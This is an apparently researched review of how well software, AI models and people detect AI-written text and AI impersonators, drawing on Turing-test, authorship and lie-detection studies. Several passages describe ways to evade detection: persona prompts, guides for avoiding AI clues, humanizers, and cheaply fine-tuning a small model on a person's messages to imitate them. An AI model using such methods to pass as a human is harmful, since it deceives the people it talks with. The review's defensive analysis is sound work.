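Desai and colleagues also asked models which lab's AI had written a text, using stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated by 34 models from 11 labs. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for 20% of those from the other eight labs. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, scored almost 100% on the first group and 35% on the second. The models associated each lab with certain habits, such as curly quotation marks and no comma before "and" in a list for GPT, and spaces around dashes for Claude.

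The strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, to Claude. A model trained on another model's output can pick up its style, and Anthropic has accused Kimi's developer of training on Claude's output. A judge who attributes a text to Claude may therefore be reading a different model's work. Even Fable 5.2 identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

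Fable 5.2 can also identify human authors, which sounds much harder because there is no short list of candidates. It named the writer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public, so the model must have recognized the reviewers from what it had learned about them elsewhere, not memorized the answers. Giving it a list of possible reviewers raised its score from 55% to 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews.

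Models are much more likely to identify writers they are familiar with. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the relevant forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with no activity there. The researchers asked models to rate their familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none by people it rated 0. Most recruits, customers and new correspondents have probably published too little for a model to recognise them.

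Much of the evidence also comes from what people write about. When a public peer review cited the reviewer's own work, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 80% of the time, compared with 17% otherwise. In another test, Opus 5.5 had to guess who might be working on a research paper's topic. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and had to name an author, it succeeded for 76%. An impostor who knows a scientist's field can imitate the subject matter and citations without copying the scientist's punctuation habits.

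### Short chats and opposite weaknesses

Chats give a detector much less to work with than essays. For *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager and colleagues took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests and asked automated judges which conversation in each pair had a human witness. GPTZero, using only the witnesses' messages, scored 89%, compared with 55% for the original interrogators. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% and GPT-5.5 scored 76%.

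GPTZero's score corresponds to a d' of about 1.8, far below the values for long documents, although the detectors and texts differ. By the formula, a judge with this sensitivity and an ideal cut-off would classify 81% of single conversations correctly. When Hager and colleagues had GPTZero classify the conversations one by one, its accuracy was 77%, which is the figure an editor with one suspicious correspondent should expect.

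Accuracy varied widely between impersonators, which the averages don't show. Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the AI witness had no persona, but only 59% of the time when it had the persona prompt. GPT-5.5 dropped from 93% to 58%, and the human interrogators from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. The persona prompt changed what the witness said about itself and how it behaved, but apparently left statistical traces of machine writing that GPTZero could still use.

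The pattern reversed for the rule-based chatbot ELIZA. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time, while GPTZero did so only 59% of the time. ELIZA often repeats parts of the user's message in stock phrases, so its answers quickly stop making sense as conversation. But it is not a language model, so its sentences lack the statistical patterns that GPTZero has learned to detect.

Detectors that rely on statistical patterns can miss a machine that generates text in an unfamiliar way, and those that rely on meaning can mistake a machine playing a convincing character for a human. Desai and colleagues found a similar weakness in Opus 5.5, which sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before modern AI, even though a false date is easy to add. When it used this argument on AI prose that expressed human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

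It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of detector and pay attention when they disagree. If GPTZero labels a correspondent AI but a general model rates them as believably human, a persona prompt could explain the difference. Hager and colleagues suggest studying such combinations but did not test one. Accusing a correspondent whenever either detector flags them would also combine the two detectors' false positives.

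Newer models may handle personas better. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and its successors are clearly more accurate on documents. The benchmark may also overstate the automated judges' accuracy, because the AI witnesses are older models than the judges, and the judges' training data could include the witnesses' writing.

DetectGPT did no better than guessing, at 46%, but it used a tiny language model to estimate probabilities. A classifier that Hager and colleagues trained on word frequencies in the witnesses' messages was right 47% of the time. Word counts separated Hamilton from Madison because each had left thousands of words, whereas these witnesses had only a few minutes to type.

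### Length, editing and language

Pangram will not judge texts of fewer than 50 words. Masrour, an engineer at the company, cites fragments such as "a chance to delve into the" as text without enough context. In the TuringHotel chats, a person would typically need nine or ten messages to reach 50 words. However, Jabarian and Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found near-zero error rates for an earlier version of Pangram on passages of 50 words or fewer. Short texts can therefore sometimes be judged accurately, but the company evidently does not trust its detector to do so.

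Longer text does not always help either. Hager and colleagues found that accuracy did not rise steadily as conversations grew longer. Length helps more clearly when the task is to name an author. Fable 5.2 named the right author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although each figure rests on about 30 stories.

Text of mixed authorship is hard to classify at any length. Shan and colleagues found that AI editing leaves a different pattern from AI writing. Editing raises lexical diversity slightly and lowers entropy, but its clearest sign is a change in lexical density, the proportion of words that carry content. As a result, edited texts were fairly easy to separate from AI-generated ones but much harder to separate from human ones.

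Commercial detectors nevertheless flag many of these texts. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), had an AI lightly edit human-written academic abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013–2015. The detectors correctly identified AI involvement in the edited abstracts, but humans were still their authors.

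Some detectors offer a "mixed" label for such cases, so users must decide whether to count "mixed" as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both very rarely labelled them "AI". False positives became much more common when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI too, and for GPTZero they rose about tenfold when less confident verdicts were also accepted.

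Results for English also don't carry over to other languages. By Pangram's own figures, cited in Kharisma's *Pangram 4 review* (2026), it misses 0.34% of AI texts in English, 3.2% in Persian and 5.3% in Urdu. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 missed 29% of AI texts in a different non-English set. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram's documentation also excludes AI translations, so the detector isn't meant to judge a machine translation of something a person honestly wrote in Turkish.

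Free detectors can fail completely, as *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found when it tested several popular ones on Kazakh. One labelled 81% of human passages as AI, and its AUROC of 0.29 means it usually gave human passages higher AI scores than machine-written ones. The researchers then raised the cut-offs until each detector flagged only 1% of a set of human texts. At that setting, none of them caught more than 1.3% of machine-written passages.

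### Confirming a claimed identity from short messages

At her usual rate of 8 per thousand words, the contributor from the earlier example would write "but" 1.2 times on average in a 150-word email to the editor. If each use is independent, about 30% of her genuine emails of that length contain no "but", and about a third contain two or more. The standardized score would be −3.3 for an email with none and +5.6 for one with two, even though she wrote both. Using more features helps, but most function words are too rare in a short message for their counts to be informative. Random variation in a rate shrinks with the square root of the text's length, so halving the variation takes four times as much text.

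The editor could instead run the email through an AI detector, but AI text is harder to detect when it imitates a particular person. Epoch AI gave three models five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero missed 10% and 11% of these imitations, respectively, although both caught nearly everything the same models wrote from a basic prompt. They missed about a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing. These passages were around 500 words long, longer than most emails, and the models had not used a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text to avoid detection.

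A general model that recognises the contributor's writing can also use that knowledge to imitate her, so it may not offer a better test. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they used, and asked it to write two comments in each user's style. They then had Opus 5.5 guess the author of each comment. For 45% of the 166 users it had both said it knew and identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of the two imitations to the user being imitated.

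This limits how much the editor can learn when the model names the expected person. Even if the model always recognised a genuine pair of comments from these users, it would be only about 2.2 times as likely to name the user when the comments were real as when this imitator wrote them. An imitator with samples of the target's writing might do better. The model attributed none of its imitations to the 149 users it neither knew nor could identify, but it couldn't confirm their genuine messages either.

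A real contributor can also fail the test if she asked a chatbot to draft her email, because the email might not show her own style. Among recent public peer reviews that Pangram labelled AI, the models identified the right reviewer in only 1–4% of cases.

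## Which kinds of expertise help

An editor who doubts that an email is genuine could show it to a colleague who often writes with AI, a specialist in its subject, a fraud investigator or a friend of the supposed sender. Each has knowledge that most judges in the Turing tests lacked. The evidence is strongest for frequent AI users, but it comes from articles of several hundred words. Subject knowledge seems to help little, hardly anyone has tested investigators, and a good imitation can fool friends.

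### People who often write with AI

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to label English non-fiction articles as human or AI. Each batch contained 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 AI articles of similar length on the same topics. The freelancers were not told which of their answers were right.

GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four non-experts, who did not use AI for writing, labelled 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI, a d' of about 0.1. Five experts, who did use AI for writing, labelled an average of 92.7% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones as AI, a d' of about 3.2. (The paper reports the experts' false-positive rate as 3.3% in its text and 4.0% in its table; the five individual rates average 3.3%.) Average confidence was similar,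 at 4.0 out of 5 for the non-experts and 4.4 for the experts.

Non-experts took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experts knew which words AI overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true. They attributed neutral prose to AI, even though many journalists aim for it.

One of the five experts came from a pilot group. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people who edited AI text, used AI frequently and had worked as writers or editors. Only four of the ten passed the screening test by labeling at least 90% of the first batch correctly. The right background was therefore not enough, and the 92.7% comes from the same articles used to select the experts.

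The four later batches are a fairer test. Across them, the experts averaged a hit rate of 85.5% and a false positive rate of 6.2%, which gives a d' of about 2.6.

| Source of the AI articles | Experts' average hit rate | Annotator 3's hit rate | Experts' average false-positive rate | Majority's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 86.7% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 100% | 10.0% | 100% |
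| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 93.3% | 4.0% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid AI clues | 74.0% | 0% | 7.3% | 100% |

The fall in the last two batches comes almost entirely from one reader, Annotator 3, who treated contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, but OpenAI's o1-pro, a newer model, also used them. Annotator 3 labelled only one article in the final batch as AI, and it was by a human. The other four annotators still caught 87–100% of the AI articles in that batch, although o1-pro had received a guide based on the clues the experts used.

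These models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters did well at identifying AI-written answers to an online survey, but the researchers thought this was mostly because respondents had made no effort to hide their AI use.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about relying on trained writers. When an AI imitated an author from a prompt, trained writers preferred a human's version for quality 83% of the time. That fell to about 38% after researchers fine-tuned the AI (trained it further) on the author's books. The writers were judging quality rather than trying to identify the AI, but the researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognise AI prose.

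### Pooling several readers

The majority verdict of Russell's five experts was right for 299 of the 300 articles, and it never labelled a human article AI. Suppose that each of five judges catches 92.7% of AI articles and that their mistakes are independent. The majority catches an article whenever at least three of them do:

majority hit rate = Σ C(5,k) × 0.927^k × 0.073^(5−k), summed over k = 3, 4 and 5, ≈ 99.7%

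C(5,k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of five. By the same calculation, if each judge has a false-positive rate of 4%, the majority has a rate of about 0.06%.

Judges who share habits gain less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The effect is easiest to see if each judge gives a score instead of a verdict. Averaging the scores of n equally good judges gives

pooled d' = d' × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

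where ρ is the correlation between two judges' scores on articles from the same kind of source. Five independent judges with a d' of 3.2 would reach 7.2. If ρ were 0.5 they would reach 4.1, and no number of extra judges could take them past about 4.5.

Russell's experts seem to have looked for different things. Annotator 1 noticed stock names, and about two-thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles did include someone named Emily or Sarah. Annotator 4 concentrated on how an article flowed, and Annotator 5 on whether the quotations sounded natural. These differences probably protected the panel when Annotator 3 failed. If the experts' errors were independent, their individual hit rates would predict that a majority vote would catch about 97% of the AI articles in the final batch. The panel caught all 30.

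Pooling judgments lowers accuracy when the judges do worse than chance. In the five-minute Turing tests, interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona were right only 27% of the time. If five such judges voted independently, the majority would be right about 13% of the time.

A panel is also slow and expensive. Russell's readers took five to seven minutes per article, and a panel of five cost about $14 per article. That may be reasonable before a serious accusation, but few editors could use a panel for every pitch.

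### Why AI experience does not always help

Knowledge of AI has been less useful in live conversation. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, analysed 4,730 online games in which an interrogator questioned one witness. Interrogators who said they knew more about language models were more accurate, and accuracy also rose with the number of games played. Frequent chatbot use made no difference. In their follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), neither knowledge of language models nor chatbot use helped.

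Frequent AI use also failed to help people judge written passages, so conversation can't be the whole explanation. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 255 native Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Those who often used AI did no better than those who rarely used it. The model doesn't explain this result either, since Russell's first batch also came from GPT-4o.

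Length explains part of the difference. The Czech passages were about 100 words long, while Russell's GPT-4o articles averaged 625. If every stretch of text added independent evidence, d' would grow with the square root of the length. Experts with a d' of 3.2 on the articles would then have a d' of about 1.3 on the short passages and would get 82% right in a forced choice. Czech participants who received no feedback got only 55.5%.

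Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how each study defined experience. The Czech researchers asked how often people used AI. Russell and colleagues looked for people who used it to write and edit, and kept only those who passed a test. One of their non-experts, who worked in finance and operations, used chatbots daily. Someone who asks a chatbot for facts or spreadsheet formulas may pay little attention to its style, whereas an editor has to notice stock phrases to remove them.

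Live chats also contain fewer of the clues that Russell's experts relied on. The experts' explanations cited vocabulary most often (53%), then sentence structure (36%). They also often mentioned formulaic conclusions and quotations that sounded alike. A persona that types a few lower-case words at a time gives few such clues. The conversations in the 2023 test averaged 323 words, including the interrogator's. Nobody seems to have tested readers as good as Russell's in live conversation, so the effect of the setting is uncertain.

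### Practice with feedback

Milička and colleagues mainly tested whether people could learn to detect AI text. Everyone judged 17 pairs of texts, but only some participants saw the right answer after each one. Those who did got 65.1% right overall (d' = 0.55), compared with 55.5% for the rest (d' = 0.20). The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair in the feedback group but not in the other, so the difference between the groups grew during the session.

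Much of this improvement seems to have come from giving up false beliefs. Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume the easier passage was human. They also expected AI to write stiff, formal prose. Several participants without feedback were wrong most of the time, which suggests they were consistently following a bad rule. No such group appeared among those who received feedback.

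Feedback also made confidence more informative. Without it, people were least accurate when they were most certain, scoring below 50% at the top of the confidence scale. With feedback, their most confident answers were much more accurate. For a recruiter or editor, this could matter as much as the higher score, because people are more likely to act on a suspicion they feel sure about.

These results are better than those of some earlier training. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that training people to recognise text from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

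But the lessons may not last. In one of the GPT-4o passages, four sentences in a row began with "I love". A judge who learned to look for such repetition would need new examples when models stopped doing it. Russell's Annotator 2, who relied heavily on the words AI overuses and had never used Claude, had this problem even without a newer model. On the Claude articles, this annotator's hit rate fell from 97% to 80% and the false-positive rate rose from zero to 30%.

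### Specialists in the subject

A doctor who reads a medical essay can notice errors that a layperson would miss. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (Doru, 2025) tested whether noticing such errors helps to identify AI. The study, run in 2023, gave 22 medical experts and 13 humanities scholars two pairs of long German essays each. In each pair, a medical student had written one essay and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written the other on the same topic.

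The medical experts identified the AI essay 72% of the time and the humanities scholars 65%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real advantage for either group. Both groups relied mainly on style, such as repetition and coherence. Errors in the content had little effect on their accuracy.

Their combined score of 70% corresponds to a d' of about 0.74, and later specialists have often done worse. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies of human detection published in 2025 and 2026. Twenty oral and maxillofacial surgeons identified the authorship of full-length research manuscripts in their own field with 54% accuracy. Seventeen readers from a medical school's admissions committee correctly classified 56% of personal statements. In another study, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and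 64% of human ones, for a d' of about 0.5.

The surgeons' manuscripts were about 2,500 words long, far longer than Russell's articles. Extra text evidently doesn't help readers much if they don't know which features to look for.

Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme were exceptions, identifying AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, although judges of medical school statements did little better than chance. The difference could come from the raters or from how researchers generated the statements. Ramos calculated each study's margin of error from the number of judges, so even a near-perfect score from two people couldn't count as clearly above chance, however many statements they read. The review's conclusion that humans are generally unreliable reasonably describes the average, but this method can overlook a few excellent judges.

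Specialists also learn what is normal in their own setting, so their clues may not work elsewhere. In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), students most consistently described AI writing as neutral and unemotional, while Wikipedia editors described it as promotional and too enthusiastic. Both descriptions could be useful, because a flat message stands out among friends, as praise does in an encyclopedia. But a Wikipedia editor who treated promotional language as a sign of AI in job applications, where everyone is promotional, would accuse many honest people.

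### Professional investigators

There is very little evidence on police officers, bank fraud teams or forensic linguists. The closest study in Ramos's review tested 21 security professionals from fields including critical infrastructure, transport security and crisis management. They judged phishing-related content in several media and were right 57% of the time. This was about as accurate as the lecturers, and gives no sign that security work by itself makes people good at detecting AI.

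Familiarity with deception may help somewhat. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) had 1,054 people judge human and AI news texts. As a group, they could not tell the two apart, but those who said they were more familiar with fake news tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). Participants rated their own familiarity, so this is weak evidence about people with professional training.

The same experiment suggests that people who screen messages all day may become less accurate. Accuracy improved over the first 15–20 texts but declined after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". If fatigue caused the decline, it would lower d' and shift the criterion towards accusation. However, participants judged only about two texts each on average, so the results for long sessions must come from a small, unusually persistent minority.

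None of these tests let the judges investigate. Fraud investigators can normally trace an account or call the supposed sender, and most of their advantage may come from doing so.

### People who know the person being imitated

Someone judging whether a message is from a friend can compare it with years of that friend's real messages. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested this ability with the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players, a friend (the target) and someone pretending to be that friend. They discuss an invented problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. When all the players were human and knew one another well, interrogators picked the real target in 17 of 30 rounds.

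The researchers then built an AI imitation of the paper's lead author, using 434,085 messages from his conversations, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, without fine-tuning. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues, who had known him for more than six years on average, each chatted with him and the AI. They picked the real author in 13 of the 20 rounds.

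Interrogators were correct in 13 of 20 rounds (65%, or a d' of about 0.54), which is not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.26). With only 20 rounds, they needed at least 15 correct answers for a statistically significant result, and a group whose true accuracy was 65% would reach that only about one time in four. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

In ten other rounds, the AI competed against a friend who was also imitating the author, and the interrogator chose the AI seven times. This result could also be due to chance.

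The rules put the friends at a disadvantage. They could not ask personal questions unrelated to the topic, and nobody had told them that a player might be an AI. When the researchers asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected an AI. The author also had to answer two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

Friends who noticed something wrong often said the AI exaggerated the author's habits. It used too many emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" in the same format and wrote "let's gooooo" early in the conversation, when he usually saves it for the end. It also failed to object when a friend called it incompetent. One interrogator recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but did not take up the subject.

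Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, ran a larger test in which people knew that their partner might be an AI. In three-minute chats, 114 participants talked either to someone they knew or to an AI imitation of that person. They rejected the real person 29.5% of the time. Combining this false-positive rate with the hit rate for each imitation gives the following values:

| AI imitation | Hit rate | d' |
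|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 94.6% | 2.15 |
| o1, prompted | 87.5% | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 75.0% | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the person's messages | 55.6% | 0.68 |

All four systems could also draw on memories taken from the person's messages. Llama was by far the smallest model, but fine-tuning made it the best imitator. Training on just 500 examples was enough for it to match Claude, and Shi and colleagues put the computing cost at less than $5. A scammer therefore doesn't need a leading model, though someone's private messages may be harder to get.

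Participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, but their accuracy did not improve from round to round, unlike in the Czech experiment. This may be because they met several kinds of imitation with different weaknesses, so learning to spot one was little help with the next. For example, the prompted models were too enthusiastic, while the fine-tuned ones changed the subject abruptly.

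Judges who knew the person were clearly better at recognizing the real replies in *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The study used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five imitations with a small model. Judges ranked the imitations' replies and the volunteer's own by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Seven acquaintances most often ranked the real reply first. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile, preferred the replies of a system that had memories of the volunteer but no fine-tuning. Acquaintances ranked systems of that kind lowest.

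The acquaintances knew how the volunteer wrote, while the strangers could judge little more than whether a reply sounded like something a person with that profile would write. But the study had one target and twelve judges, who ranked isolated replies and could not ask questions. Its statistical tests also appear to treat rankings by the same judge as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

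In the Personal Imitation Game, how often interrogators texted the person being imitated and how much experience they had with AI predicted their accuracy. The strength of the friendship did not, although the samples were small. Shi and colleagues found that siblings and close friends struggled if they rarely texted the person.

The questions people asked may also have mattered. Participants in *IMPersona* consistently exposed the AI when they asked about recent events, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their friend was at that moment. Asking outright whether it was an AI did not work. These imitations had no access to live information, though, and one that could search the web could answer the halftime show question.

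## Whether motivation and pressure improve judgement

One might expect judges with much to lose to do better than the volunteers in most of these experiments. This assumes that people try harder when they have more at stake, that trying harder helps them get more out of the evidence, and that the evidence contains enough to tell an AI from a human.

For text, the third premise is mostly true, since software and a few experienced editors of AI prose detect signs that other readers miss. The first two are less certain. High stakes can change a judge's verdicts without making them more accurate, by changing how much evidence the judge needs before deciding that something is an AI, or they can raise only the judge's confidence.

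### Paying people to be right

*Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) tested whether payment or a warning helps people detect deepfakes, which are videos that AI has altered to misrepresent someone. The study showed 210 people, mostly British, 16 videos of about ten seconds each. Half the videos were deepfakes, and participants knew this. Of the participants, 72 could earn a £3 bonus if their answer to one randomly chosen video was right, 64 read a warning about the harm deepfakes can do, and 74 got neither.

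The paid group got 9.24 videos right on average, and the group with neither got 9.11. Sensitivity averaged 0.48 and hardly differed between groups, and the criterion didn't differ either. People in all three groups leaned towards answering "authentic" (c = 0.52). They were about 78% confident in their answers, but only 58% were right.

Köbis and colleagues conclude that people lacked ability, not motivation. But the payment did not raise motivation, which over three-quarters of participants rated 6 or 7 out of 7, so the experiment could not show whether trying harder helps. The reward was also small, worth about 19p per correct answer on average, so someone who improved from 58% to 68% could expect an extra 30p. Given the spread of scores, the results are also compatible with a true gain of four or five percentage points.

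Financial incentives may do more to correct overconfidence than to improve detection. Köbis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people overestimated their ability to detect AI-written text, but stopped doing so when they could earn money by estimating their performance accurately.

A bonus also made little difference in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which tested people on a related task, checking facts in AI output. Raters were 67.3% accurate without a bonus and 68.9% accurate with one, a difference that could easily be chance. When raters had AI assistance, those with a bonus scored slightly lower.

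What people are paid for may matter. In *Closing the Motivation Gap*, Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed 1,421 Americans real photographs with true or misleading captions. Most first learned to do a reverse image search, which finds where else a picture has appeared online. Some then earned cash or a badge for correct verdicts, and others earned the same rewards just for doing the search. The study measured discernment, which is how well people's ratings separated true captions from misleading ones, on a scale from −4 to 4.

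| Reward | Discernment | Intention to search in future (1–5) | Same intention a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for searching | 0.25 | 4.34 | 4.12 |
| Badge for searching | 0.07 | 4.09 | 3.89 |
| Cash for correct verdicts | 0.02 | 4.11 | 3.83 |
| Badge for correct verdicts | −0.21 | 3.93 | 3.85 |
| None | −0.04 | 3.94 | 3.69 |

Discernment improved significantly only when judges were paid to search, and the gain was small. Still, it makes sense that effort helps more when it brings in new evidence than when the judge just looks harder at the same evidence.

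People who had earned rewards for correct verdicts had the best discernment a week later, when no rewards were offered. Qian and colleagues take this as a lasting improvement in skill. However, four of the six posts were repeats, and participants had learned immediately from the rewards whether they were right, so some may have remembered the answers.

Teaching people about AI images has sometimes improved their accuracy more than paying them has. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews experiments on AI-generated faces, including one in which average accuracy rose from 48% to 59% with training. In another, training raised accuracy on fake images from 52% to 65%, but without the figure for real faces, the gain could just mean that people said "fake" more often.

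No published study seems to combine real experts, real stakes and current AI models. No one seems to have compared paid and unpaid judges of a live AI impersonator, in text or by voice.

### When effort helps and when it hurts

In *Motivation and interpersonal sensitivity*, Hall, Blanch and colleagues (2009) ran 11 experiments with 1,369 students to test whether motivation helps people judge others. They offered prizes of up to $100, described the task as a sign of intelligence or urged students to do their best. None of this helped students judge feelings, status or personality, which they did mostly from faces, gestures and tone of voice (an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations). Motivation did help them remember what someone had said (0.32 standard deviations).

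This is mildly encouraging for judges of text. A motivated editor may be more likely to notice that a correspondent's story has changed since the last email. But these memory experiments used instructions rather than money to motivate people, and remembering a sentence doesn't mean knowing whether a machine would write it. Hall and colleagues point out that effort can't make up for missing knowledge.

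Trying harder could make judges less accurate if they have the wrong idea of what humans are like. Most interrogators in the five-minute Turing tests mistook GPT-4.5's persona for the human because it matched their idea of a human. If they had applied that idea more carefully and consistently, they would probably have been wrong more often.

Two experiments on lie detection found that motivation reduced accuracy. In *Genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration … or is it?* (Porter, McCabe and colleagues, 2007), 151 people watched 12 speakers describe personal experiences, some of them invented. Highly motivated judges were right 46% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. They caught fewer liars and accused more honest speakers, so their sensitivity was lower. With a neutral criterion, d' would be −0.20 for the highly motivated judges and 0.51 for the others.

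The motivated judges were also more confident. In Dalhousie University's *Detecting deception* (2007), co-author Michael Woodworth says that overconfident judges spent less time reflecting on their decisions. Even false feedback reduced the harm, perhaps because any feedback made people stop and think.

The other experiment, in *Detecting Deception and Judge's Involvement* (Forrest and Feldman, 2000), found that less involved judges detected lies better. Forrest and Feldman had predicted this because they expected involved judges to concentrate on a speaker's words and miss nonverbal signs. A text chat has no gestures or expressions to miss, so this explanation can't apply there. Harm from motivation also seems to be the exception, since Hall and colleagues found five other experiments in which money had no significant effect on reading nonverbal cues.

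The best argument that high stakes improve judgement comes from ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016). They argue that people register lies unconsciously, and that this affects their conscious judgements when missing a lie would do more harm than showing distrust. But judges would also catch more liars just by accusing more people, so a higher hit rate alone would not support the theory. It is also unclear whether people have any such unconscious reaction to a machine.

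### What carries over from lie detection

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the largest review of human lie detection, found that 24,483 judges were right about 54% of the time, with an average d' of 0.24. Only about 12% of the groups had any special incentive, so the 54% mostly describes people with little at stake.

The review also includes 2,842 professionals, such as police officers, judges and auditors. In 20 direct comparisons, they were no more accurate than other people. Across all the studies, professionals believed 52% of statements and non-professionals 56%. Professional experience may therefore make people more suspicious without making them better at telling lies from truths, although the difference in suspicion was smaller in the direct comparisons and could have been due to chance.

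High stakes for the liar don't seem to help the judge either. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) combined results from 144 groups of speakers to estimate how accurately a statistical formula could detect lies from several signs at once. The estimated accuracy was about 68%, and lies told under strong pressure, mostly to cover up crimes, were no easier to detect. Hartwig and Bond suggest that honest people under the same pressure show similar signs. Bond and DePaulo found that people with a strong reason to be believed looked less truthful whether or not they were lying.

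Signs of nervousness are even less reliable when the impostor is a machine. An AI may not have anything like a fear of being caught, while an honest applicant suspected of being a bot may well be nervous. A judge who treats hesitation or a shaky voice as suspicious could trust the AI and accuse the applicant. Nervousness could help expose only a human operator who has to speak in person.

Lies also offer less evidence than AI text does. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers two explanations for poor lie detection: judges look for the wrong signs, or lies leave few signs to find. Zhao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between failures of readout and encoding. Even a formula that combines several signs catches lies only moderately well, whereas a simple classifier rarely confused GPT-5's answers with people's. Judges of AI text therefore have more to gain from learning the right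 signs than judges of lies do.

Many people have firm but mistaken ideas about the signs of lying. According to Levine (2018), people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact. His truth-default theory holds that people normally believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. This usually works, because most statements are honest. When people uncover a lie, they often do so through outside evidence. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people recalled discovering lies days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people.

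The same default probably helps AI impersonators go unnoticed. People in a Turing test know that they may be talking to a machine, but someone answering an ordinary email has no such warning. The friends in the Personal Imitation Game had no warning either, and most never suspected an AI. Experiments that warn participants may therefore overestimate how often people would notice an AI in practice. High stakes could help by prompting a check that people would otherwise skip.

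Knowing what someone stands to gain can also help. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges who knew the speaker's incentive detected lies almost perfectly, but the researchers had designed the incentive to predict lying. Every writer who pitches to an editor wants to get published, so that motive doesn't separate a real writer from an AI.

### Rare impostors and little time

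Professionals who screen for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group later attributed much of the effect to a change in criterion, meaning that people who rarely find a target become less willing to say they see one. They may also stop searching sooner.

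Expertise and high stakes don't stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. In 2013 Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

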